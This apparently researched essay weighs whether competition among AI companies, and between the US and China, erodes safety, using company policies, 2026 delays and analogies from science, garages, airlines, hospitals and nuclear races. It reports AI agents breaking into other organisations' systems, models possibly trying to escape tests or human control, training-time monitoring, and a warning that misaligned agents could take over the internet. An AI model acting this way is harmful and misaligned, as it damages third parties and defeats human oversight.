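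Companies publish a little about each part of their safety investment, but rarely enough to work out a trend. For example, Dario Amodei said in November that Anthropic had moved "dozens" of employees to security, safeguards and alignment and was moving "over 100 more", according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks*. If the total were 150 people, that would be 15% of a company of 1,000 but 3% of a company of 5,000. Any trend would also have to account for departures. By August, OpenAI had lost its head of ethics and several senior alignment staff, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

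The best figure on compute comes from OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimated that its new system for monitoring models during training and testing uses roughly 20% as much compute as those models use when they run (their inference compute). As The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI did not say what share of its total compute it monitors. Monitoring would add 2% to the total if that share is a tenth, and 10% if it is half. For comparison, Gan assumed in modeling the race that companies devote 5% of their compute to safety of all kinds.

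A growing safety budget is also weak evidence that a company is giving safety higher priority. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026. A company growing that fast could spend five times as much on safety and still be spending a smaller share of its revenue on it.

Published evaluations are easy to count, but counting them gives a paragraph the same weight as a 186-page report. Delays are probably the most informative measure, because a company that delays gives its rivals time they can use. However, outsiders usually learn of a delay only when the company chooses to announce it, and the company can present an ordinary engineering delay as caution.

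Testing time would be a good measure if companies reported it consistently. In April 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which came out in 2023, as critics of the race would expect. But OpenAI wrote the same month that it had built automated tests to keep up with more frequent model updates, alongside slower "deep dives" by experts. Automation can shorten a review without making it worse, so to judge the shorter reviews, someone would have to check how many dangerous behaviours they missed.

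### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its rules for dangerous models if another developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". In that case, it says, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

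The condition about overall risk may not stop OpenAI from relaxing its rules. Once a rival has released a model that helps people attack power grids, a second such model may add little to the total danger. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. The clause is evidence that OpenAI expected competition to strain its rules, but not that OpenAI has used it.

Anthropic's equivalent promise got weaker in three steps. The company published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones. It described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, trace how the exceptions grew:

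1. In 2023 Anthropic allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe.
2. In the second version, from October 2024, it was enough that another developer had passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards.
3. On February 24, 2026 Anthropic dropped the commitment to pause and turned several of its stricter safeguards into recommendations for the whole industry.

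One of those recommendations is security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model's weights. Anthropic hopes to achieve this, but in the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) it now writes of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It kept its existing protections, including filters against help with biological weapons.

Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive at the company told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, according to Firstpost.

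This is the clearest evidence that competition lowers safety commitments, but several things weaken it. Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was acting on a prediction about its rivals. It also had other reasons for changing the policy. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit it. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said that the highest level of security wasn't currently possible for anyone. A company that wants more freedom to sell its models also has a reason to blame its competitors.

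Williams and Freund doubted that Anthropic would have paused under the old policy. But they thought dropping the promise to pause made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a public promise would have drawn scrutiny that a frank risk report will not draw. Even so, they preferred an honest policy to one the company would not follow. They suggested that Anthropic could have promised a minimum number of safety staff or a minimum budget, which would have cost little and given outsiders something to check.

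Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving models that could automate or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. If it has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model is being careful, it will delay until it can match their level of care.

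Neither promise covers the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one is careless. In that situation, Anthropic's policy would let it resemble the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, which takes only as much care as its lead allows. Anthropic does say it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases.

### The slowdowns of 2026

OpenAI slowed down first. On August 7, internal tests suggested that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might be able to find and exploit serious flaws in well-defended systems on its own. OpenAI's framework classifies this capability as "Critical", and the company had committed to pausing development at that point. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to its agents'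 break-in at Hugging Face in July, but that the break-in had made them more urgent.

For two weeks, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It put its largest planned run on hold and did smaller ones to check how the models behaved. Many other jobs involving Astra had to wait until the company could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also began monitoring a wider range of work. If staff cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes, they are supposed to stop the activity.

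Anthropic, usually the more openly cautious of the two, had said days earlier that it did not need to pause because its safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after the worrying test results. The new safeguards may have worked, but OpenAI both set the standard and judged whether it had met it. On September 28 the company halted the rollout of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

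Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei announced on November 30 that the company had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building a new model, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the time would go mainly to protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic will wait longer if it is not satisfied by January.

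A six-week delay is a real setback when rivals are close, but Anthropic is also moving much faster than it used to. The research group METR reviewed the company's internal data and estimated that its models' performance on well-specified tasks was improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. At that rate, even if all progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would bring as much progress as about 92 weeks at the old pace. The delay applies only to pretraining, so some progress will continue during those six weeks.

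Altman wrote on the same day as Amodei that slowing down had put OpenAI at a real competitive disadvantage, The Free Press Journal reported. If he is right, developers do lose ground by being cautious, but not always enough to deter them. He also has reason to stress the disadvantage, because it makes OpenAI's restraint look more impressive and strengthens its case for standards that would bind its rivals too. He and Greg Brockman proposed a starting point for such standards in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

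The August pause had no obvious effect on sales. By late September, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business spending on AI tracked by the expenses company Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Standard's *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*. Altman had said in August that the pause would affect later releases, so it may have hurt OpenAI later, with GPT-6.1 or the large run it put on hold.

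Outside experts were cautiously positive about these slowdowns. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and said a lab should take as long as it needs to meet a safety standard, instead of waiting for a fixed period. Anthropic's delay partly fits that approach, because January is only the earliest date. Andrew Freedman of the AI safety group Fathom thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said whether it lasted would depend on market pressure and how hard alignment is to verify. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions", and told Fortune (2026) that serious preventative controls still seemed to be missing.

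Competition can also undermine a safety promise after a company has made it. Anthropic and then OpenAI committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The newsletter thezvi reported that neither has fully done so, partly to protect their intellectual property. Outsiders do have more access than before.

### When safety helps a company compete

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can improve safety as well as weaken it, and he calls the improvement a "Race to the Top". He says many people join Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did so. After a few have done this, he says, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

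This is plausible, since AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of researchers. But the evidence is a chief executive's account of conversations with people who had just agreed to work for him. thezvi worries that candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which could mislead other companies about why they lost those candidates. An anonymous survey of people who had offers from several labs would be more convincing, particularly if it also covered pay.

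thezvi's larger objection is that the strategy requires Anthropic to keep up with the leaders, which speeds everyone else up too. Amodei accepts that there is a tension. He says that being ahead lets Anthropic pull other companies up with more force but also accelerates the field, and that the strategy still works to some extent from behind. That makes it a weak reason to insist on being first.

There is less evidence that safety helps with sales. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, closing at $106.45. The price would probably have fallen if investors had expected the six-week delay to seriously hurt the business. But the company had been public for only 11 days, and a one-day price change can have many causes. Amodei also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead to do what it thought was right, which, if true, means safety did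 not pay for itself in those cases.

Companies have a strong commercial reason to protect their model weights, because a rival that stole them would get the result of a very expensive training run. The security work behind Anthropic's delay therefore protects its business as well as the public. Amodei also described highly restricted computing clusters meant to make the company's model designs harder to steal. Competition probably increases spending on this kind of safety, even if it reduces spending on dangers that no customer or competitor would notice.

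### Chinese developers

Only five of the ten leading Chinese developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built, published safety evaluation results with any release over the past year, according to a figure from the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI that The Korea Times published in September 2026. This is a lenient measure, because it counts a developer that reported results for just one release.

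Safety reporting looks much worse when measured by release rather than by company. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026), a column about safety in China's AI industry, cites an analysis of 857 model releases from 2021 to mid-September 2026. Developers had published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. This is compatible with Concordia's finding, because a company that reports on one of its 20 releases passes Concordia's test but has a report for only 5% of its models. The longer period also includes many early models that were too weak to be very dangerous.

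OpenAI and Anthropic would pass Concordia's test easily. OpenAI said in 2025 that it would keep publishing its findings with every frontier release, as it had for GPT-4o, o1 and others. Anthropic's policy requires a report every three to six months on the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally. Williams and Freund said in March that no other frontier company explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

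This isn't a fair comparison of the two countries, because Concordia counted ten Chinese developers, while the best American evidence comes from the companies that publish most. A list of ten American developers would include some that publish less. Differences in law also explain part of the gap in publishing. California requires large developers to report on catastrophic risks every quarter, and the EU's code of practice calls for safety and security reports. Chinese law has focused more on the political content of model outputs, so a Chinese company could follow every rule and still publish nothing about loss of control.

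Concordia found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. The significance of this increase depends on how fast Chinese AI research grew overall. Paper counts are also a poor guide to what companies spend on safety, since universities and state laboratories write many of the papers.

Chinese AI companies have done more about safety in recent months, according to Thorbecke. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with independent tests for frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid an outside group to assess whether V4 Pro could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Zhipu reviewed GLM-5.3's security before publishing its weights in stages. Alibaba kept its most powerful version closed, although a company might also do that to make money.

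These developers were competing hard with American companies throughout, so competition evidently doesn't rule out improvement. Thorbecke thinks they were responding to the debate abroad and to pressure at home, where officials have announced plans for a law covering AI from development to use. It is too early to tell whether the new practices will last. A count of releases from October 2026 on, using the same method as the analysis of 857, would show whether they have spread beyond a few flagship models.

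### American rivals and Chinese ones

American companies seem to face the most immediate pressure from each other. In September, days after Amodei had called for the industry to slow down, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's Astra, according to three people who spoke to Reuters. One of them said the company was still evaluating the model's safety. Investors were asking whether OpenAI would take Anthropic's business customers just as both companies prepared to sell shares. Users of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, had spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

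Amodei's own figures support this. He put the usual gap between the leading American companies at a few months at most, and their usual lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months, WPXI reported. A six-week delay would use up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, compared with 12% to 23% of a lead of six to 12 months over a Chinese developer. Even if the lead over China were only the 93 days that Raschka measured for open-weight models, Anthropic would still be ahead after the delay.

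China matters more to the argument about stopping completely. Amodei rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Chinese companies also push prices down by offering cheaper open-weight models, and a company with thinner profits has less to spend on anything, including safety. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors also depends on China. It applies only if all the relevant competitors are careful, so one careless Chinese lab among them would release Anthropic from the promise even if every American company were careful.

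A company that cuts a month of testing to launch before an American rival is responding mainly to that rival, even if it cites China as the reason. A rule that applied equally to every American developer would remove much of that pressure without China's cooperation. It would do less to ease the fear of losing a lead to China over a year or more.

### What a causal test would need

None of this shows how much safety work companies would have done with less competition, mainly because more capable models increase both competition and danger. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. Companies then had a new reason to be careful just as competition was increasing. Someone who compared Anthropic before and after Astra's release might conclude that competition had made it more cautious, when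 the break-ins may have been the reason.

A better test would use an event that increased competition for some companies but not others, without changing how dangerous their models were, perhaps a rival's surprise price cut. Researchers would compare days of testing, safety staff and safety compute at affected and unaffected companies, before and after the event. The companies would need to record these figures in the same way and share them even when the results were embarrassing.

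The small number of frontier developers is another problem. Suppose a price cut affected six companies, and each would otherwise have been equally likely to lengthen or shorten its testing. The probability of all six shortening it by chance would be 1 in 64. The probability of five or more doing so would be 7 in 64, or about 11%, which is too high for the result to be convincing. Researchers would probably have to combine several such events over a few years.

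Experiments with people avoid some of these problems but are much less realistic. Players in Fernández Domingos and Han's artificial race were more likely to cut corners after an opponent had, but they were not engineers with a product to launch. A more useful experiment would give staff at AI companies the same test results for an imaginary model and ask whether they would release it. Some would read that an American rival was about to launch, some that a Chinese rival was, and some would read nothing about rivals. Comparing their answers would help separate the effects of the two kinds of rivalry, though people may not do in a real launch what they say they would do in a survey.

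## What other industries and past arms races show

Economists have tested whether competition lowers quality in fields that keep much better records than AI companies do. They have found that it sometimes lowers quality and sometimes raises it, and the reasons help in judging what to expect from AI.

### Scientists racing to publish

Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database, which scores how well each structure fits the experimental data. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, used these scores to test whether scientists who expect competition do faster and worse work. They first predicted how many citations each structure would attract, using only facts known before the work started. Proteins with high predicted citations were more than 60% more likely to have rival teams working on them at once.

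Scientists finished these promising structures about two and a half months sooner than unpromising ones, and their quality was 0.7 standard deviations lower. But promising proteins might be harder to solve. To check, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that aimed to map as many proteins as possible and cared much less about publishing first. In these groups, quality fell less as proteins became more promising. The difference suggests that competition alone made work on promising proteins over four months faster and 0.4 standard deviations worse. If the scores follow a bell curve, that would move an average structure to about the bottom third.

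They also ran an experiment that asked 309 structural biologists to imagine having early results for a project. Some read that a rival team was probably doing the same work, and others that one probably wasn't. Those who expected a rival planned to submit after 11 months, compared with 17 for the others. They planned only slightly fewer quality checks, but scientists may not like to admit skipping them. Researchers in other fields gave similar answers about speed.

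Scientists rush even though coming second does not ruin them. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2023) finds that a team that loses the race is only 2.6% less likely to publish. AI developers could therefore cut corners even if they don't believe that the winner gets a decisive advantage.

AI developers also work largely in secret and can save time by testing less, so this study applies fairly well to AI. The main difference is that bad work in AI can be harder to repair. Later teams solved many of the rushed protein structures again and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality, at a total cost of roughly $2.3 billion to $6.6 billion since 1971. An AI company can fix a model that writes poor code, but it can't undo a release that has helped someone start an epidemic.

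### Test stations that pass dirty cars

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete by charging less. They make much more money from repairs than from tests, and drivers whose cars fail are 11% less likely to come back the next year. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 to see whether garages with more rivals passed more cars.

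Each extra rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed anyway, this means garages passed about one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed.

Bennett and colleagues did not assign rivals to garages at random, but two comparisons make other explanations less likely. First, stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, have no customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when they had more neighbours. Second, each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points for cars from before 2001, which were easier to cheat on under the rules, but had almost no effect for newer cars. The stricter test for newer cars removed almost all of the effect of competition, even though garages still wanted to keep their customers.

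Carmakers may respond to competition in the same way. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that linked fiercer competition to more cheating on emissions.

The garages resemble AI auditors more than AI developers. Under the White House Accord, each company hires its own outside auditor, much as a driver chooses a garage. An auditor who fails a model might lose the client to a more lenient firm. Bennett and colleagues cite a similar case in finance, where bond ratings rose after a third rating agency entered the market. An auditor judging a frontier model's safety has far more discretion than a mechanic reading a car's computer, so leniency would be harder to detect.

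### Airlines and hospitals

Competition did not make American flying more dangerous overall. When the government stopped controlling airline fares and routes in 1978, many people feared that airlines would save money on safety. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the research, found that accident rates kept falling about as fast as before. A passenger's risk of dying on a domestic jet flight fell from 1 in 2.5 million in 1971–78 to 1 in 7.4 million in 1979–86. Accidents that began with equipment failure, which critics had expected poor maintenance to cause, fell by 71%.

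Financial pressure still seems to matter for individual airlines. Rose reports that when an airline's operating margin rose by five percentage points, its fatal accident rate fell by more than 15% the following year. The link was strongest for small and medium-sized airlines. A later study found instead that accident risk was highest when airlines were very close to their financial targets and fell as they moved further above or below them (BYU News, *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines’ profitability and their accident rates*).

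Passengers did little to punish unsafe airlines or aircraft. After a DC-10 crashed in Iowa in 1989, about a third of travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 avoided it for two weeks, but bookings were almost back to normal within two months. Government rules probably did more to make flying safer. The 1978 reform freed fares and routes but left the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in charge of safety. When the FAA tightened its rules for small commuter airlines around the same time, their passenger death rate fell by more than half.

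In the 1990s, hospitals in England competed mainly on price, and buyers had little information about quality. Propper, Burgess and Gossage, in *Competition and quality*, found that competition shortened waiting times but was associated with more deaths from heart attacks. Buyers could see waiting times more easily than death rates.

In 2006 the government fixed the prices hospitals received, required doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals, and began publishing more about quality. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2011) compared hospitals before and after the reform. It found that a 10% fall in market concentration, meaning more competition, cut the heart-attack death rate by about 2.5%, or a third of a percentage point from an average of 13.2%. Hospitals did not spend more to achieve this. *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?* (2011) also found that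 heart-attack deaths fell in more competitive areas after the reform.

The government introduced fixed prices and better information at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement. The reform did not help every patient. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that hospitals with more rivals provided worse hip and knee replacements, probably because they lost money on them at the fixed price and so had little reason to compete for those patients.

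### The Manhattan Project after Germany fell behind

American work on the atomic bomb began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. In November 1944 an Allied intelligence mission captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg. The mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, concluded from them that Germany was nowhere near making a bomb.

Joseph Rotblat left the Los Alamos laboratory at the end of 1944 after hearing that the Germans had given up their bomb project. He is the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. Almost everyone else stayed, though many did not know what Goudsmit had found. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, later testified that they had never worked harder than after Germany surrendered in May 1945.

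Officials did not treat the news as a reason to stop. Goudsmit recalled telling an army officer that the United States would not have to use its own bomb now. The officer replied that if the country had such a weapon, it would use it.

Other scientists objected to how the government might use the bomb, but not to finishing it. In June 1945 a committee in Chicago led by James Franck proposed demonstrating the bomb in an uninhabited place. In July about 70 scientists signed a petition by Leo Szilard, who had helped start the American effort. The petition, which President Truman apparently never saw, asked him not to use the bomb on Japan unless Japan had refused publicly stated surrender terms.

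The case is an imperfect test because the United States was still at war with Japan, the government had spent most of the project's $2 billion, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union. But it shows that people who start a project because of a race can have other reasons to continue it. If American AI companies learned that Beijing had no interest in superintelligence, they would still want to win customers and outdo each other.

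Not all the carelessness came from racing, either. Harry Daghlian received a fatal dose of radiation in an experiment he ran by hand at Los Alamos on August 21, 1945, days after Japan announced its surrender. Louis Slotin received a fatal dose in a similar experiment with the same plutonium core nine months later, when no other country was close to having a bomb.

### The missile gap

After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, many Americans believed the Soviets would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence estimated that the Soviet Union could have 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. John F. Kennedy made this "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

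In September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, US intelligence cut its estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number was probably four. The United States already had dozens of intercontinental missiles and other missiles on submarines, so the gap was in America's favour.

Both Soviet and American officials had reasons to exaggerate Soviet strength. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, boasted about his missiles to deter an attack. The US Air Force wanted more missiles of its own and produced higher estimates of the Soviet arsenal than the Central Intelligence Agency did. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the missile gap, but he kept them secret.

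Correcting the mistake did not reverse the policy. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the administration sped up its missile programmes that spring. It kept expanding them after the September estimate, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles and 41 missile submarines. McNamara admitted in 1967 that the country had built more than it needed, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a response to American expansion. By about 1970 the Soviet Union had more land-based intercontinental missiles than the United States.

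Fear of a surprise missile attack also led the Air Force to take more risks. It kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air so that they would survive an attack on their bases. In January 1961, one of these planes broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government engineer later concluded that a single switch had prevented one of the bombs from exploding.

Estimates of China's progress in AI are easier to check when the models are public, but people can still exaggerate what a company or government has not released. Sam Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" is a small example. The missile gap suggests that such a false claim could cause a real build-up before anyone corrected it, and that the other side might then respond.

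### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Competition is more likely to improve safety when customers can both see it and want it. Anyone could look up the quality of a protein structure, but scientists still rushed because being first brought more credit. New York drivers knew exactly what they were buying and preferred a lenient test. AI customers can see and want everyday reliability, but these conditions mostly fail for the worst dangers. Customers can't tell from ordinary use whether a model would try to escape a test, and some would prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

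It also helps if the careless party pays for accidents. An airline that crashes loses an aircraft, pays higher insurance premiums and may lose customers for a while. Even so, Rose found that fatal crashes reduced an airline's share price by only about 1% to 2% on average over the next two days. AI only partly meets this condition. A company can lose business or face a lawsuit after a serious failure, but much of the harm may fall on people who never used its model, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. A company also can't pay out more than it is worth, so the threat of a lawsuit doesn't reflect the full cost of a catastrophe.

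A regulator can make up for some of this by setting a minimum that all competitors must meet. Airlines had such a minimum throughout deregulation, but frontier AI mostly lacks one, and none covers developers in both countries. The White House Accord is voluntary, California's law requires reports but doesn't set a standard for how safe a model must be, and China's binding rules deal mainly with what the public can read.

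The evidence from the New York garages suggests that if Washington required American companies to meet a minimum standard, the tests would have to be hard to cheat on. It would also help if the government, not the companies, chose the auditors.

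## The case for and against an agreement with the rival

Even a strict American standard would not cover a dangerous model that a Chinese company releases. Washington needs Beijing's help to deal with such a model, and people who have dealt with China disagree about whether to seek it. They often have different agreements in mind, such as an emergency phone line or a cap on compute, and many objections to a cap do not apply to a phone line.

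### Dangers that cross borders

Each country can suffer from the other's mistakes. A terrorist in Texas could download a model published by a Chinese company, and an AI agent that escaped from a lab in California could break into a Shanghai hospital's computers. Most of the companies known to have had such break-ins are American, but Trager (2026), writing in *Foreign Affairs*, also names the Chinese developer Tencent.

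McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, accepts in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that both countries face these dangers and will eventually have to cooperate. But he doubts that a shared danger is enough to persuade Beijing to act. He thinks Chinese leaders worry much more about falling further behind the United States than about terrorists with AI models.

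Trump has also put the race ahead of slowing down. But McGuire's objection is about how much a government would give up for safety. It is a good reason to doubt that China would accept a cap, though it gives little reason to doubt that China would accept a measure requiring almost no sacrifice.

### Warnings and what talks reveal

A warning can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack. In June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson told Moscow over the hotline that the American planes heading towards the fighting were going to help the ship. Soviet commanders could otherwise have concluded that the United States was joining the war.

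But a government that had launched a cyberattack on purpose would also call it an accident. A warning about an escaped AI agent would be more convincing if it included the addresses the agent was working from and the software flaws it was using, because a deliberate attacker would not want to reveal how to stop the attack. The information officials agree to include in a warning may therefore matter more than the hotline itself, provided that China answers, which it has not always done.

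Each side also learns from talks what the other fears. Jeannette Chu, the former export-control attaché, said at an Asia Society event that talking reveals China's "successes and failures", Chow reported. Even in the unsuccessful Geneva session, the Americans found out that Chinese officials cared more about chips than about runaway AI, and McGuire builds much of his case on that discovery.

Officials can exaggerate or hide their fears, and American officials give away information too. A government would learn more by comparing what the other government says in talks with what it tells its own companies to do.

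### Safety measures that rivals have shared

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up the hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. In August they signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

The United States also told its rival about permissive action links, electronic locks that American engineers had developed to stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. In December 1962 John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described them in a public speech, partly in the hope that the Soviet Union would fit something similar. Americans would be safer if no rogue Soviet officer could fire a missile, and the idea of a lock revealed very little about how to build a bomb. In the 1990s the United States went much further and paid for equipment to protect Russian warheads and nuclear material.

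China took part in a smaller effort from the mid-1990s, when American and Chinese weapons laboratories worked together on guarding and tracking nuclear material. They demonstrated their methods in Beijing in 1998, but the work stopped soon afterwards, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. The two countries could cooperate on safety even in a very secret field, but a spying scandal ended that cooperation.

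McGuire objects that the Cuban missile crisis gave American and Soviet leaders a personal fear of catastrophe that Chinese leaders have never had. He says US–Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive before the crisis. That is a little too strong, because both countries signed the 1959 Antarctic Treaty, which banned nuclear explosions in Antarctica. But neither had much use for nuclear weapons there, so he is probably right that leaders had to be frightened before they would make harder agreements.

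Sharing safety methods with a rival is harder for AI than for nuclear weapons. A lock on a missile does not make it fly further, but training methods that get a model to do what people intend can also make it a better product or a better weapon. Sharing incident reports and advice on securing a lab does much less to improve a rival's AI.

### What Beijing could gain by talking

Beijing may want talks to drag on without achieving anything, a worry Kimmel takes seriously because long negotiations can delay changes that China does not want. Either government might also use the talks to look responsible or to put off binding rules.

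Delay harms the United States only if Washington holds back during the talks, which it does not always do. It tightened its rules on renting chips days before the November summit. But a year earlier it had suspended a blacklist rule as part of a trade truce, so delay can do harm when the same officials negotiate every issue. Singer, who supports talks, would rule out easing chip controls in return for Chinese safety promises. He considers a wider settlement of the AI rivalry neither realistic nor desirable.

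Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, raised another worry, telling Semafor that a channel with China would probably involve theft of intellectual property. James Lankford, a Republican senator, supported the talks, so opinion does not depend only on party.

Singer's answer is to limit what officials share. They could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. They would keep back the prompts they use to get sensitive data out of a model, and any specialist biological knowledge that could increase the danger. This limit may be hard to keep, because an expert who properly explains how to test whether a model can help make a virus may have to say which steps in making it are difficult.

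Talks can also improve China's standing. In *China’s AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, Wong and Fedasiuk (2026) argue that Beijing earns diplomatic rewards from its work on AI governance even if much of that work is for show. They still want the United States to take part, because they think China will have more influence over the rules if Washington stays away.

### Limits that only one side keeps

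The United States gave up biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it and the Soviet Union signed a convention banning them. The Soviet Union broke the convention by running a large secret programme until the early 1990s. Under an AI agreement, an American company that broke a limit would have to worry about leaks, lawsuits and journalists, while a Chinese company with official backing would have less to fear.

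The Soviet deception did relatively little harm to the United States, because President Nixon's government had already decided that biological weapons had limited military use. A country that slowed its AI development while its rival secretly sped up could suffer much more.

People who favour limits reply that a good agreement would not depend on trust. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes giving auditors comprehensive access to the major companies in both countries.

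The risk depends on how soon the honest country would notice the cheating. Suppose both countries agreed that developers must stop for 60 days after each new generation of models, and China secretly ignored the rule. The United States would lose up to 60 days of its lead per generation. A three-month lead would run out during the second generation, and an eight-month lead after about four. If the United States could detect the cheating within one generation and then leave the agreement, it would still be ahead in both cases. The 1963 test ban allowed such an exit, with three months' notice.

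China has its own reason to refuse a limit. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Beijing would pause while American firms held a lead. It probably would not if the pause made that lead permanent and offered nothing else. But a slower pace would make second place less dangerous. In the earlier example, a country three months behind had models one-eighth as capable as the leader's when ability doubled every month, and 84% as capable when it doubled every year. A rule that slowed both countries could leave China the same number of months behind but much better able to defend itself.

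### McGuire's case for pressure

McGuire supports talks only if they are limited to safety and leave out export controls, which the United States would tighten at the same time in a campaign of "maximum pressure". He sees only two other ways to change Beijing's mind. Washington could let China catch up and hope it behaves well, or wait for an AI disaster to frighten Chinese leaders.

McGuire thinks closing the loopholes in the controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 to 24 months. China would then fear American models enough to want even modest limits on them. It would also be more likely to keep to the deal, since the United States could use its better models to catch and punish cheating.

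The plan may take too long. Even if the controls stopped Chinese progress completely, an eight-month lead would take another 10 months to reach 18 months. If they halved China's pace, it would take 20 months. In September, Amodei said a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months. His own timetable has a similar problem. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he wants to widen the lead over three to five years to leave more room for negotiating limits.

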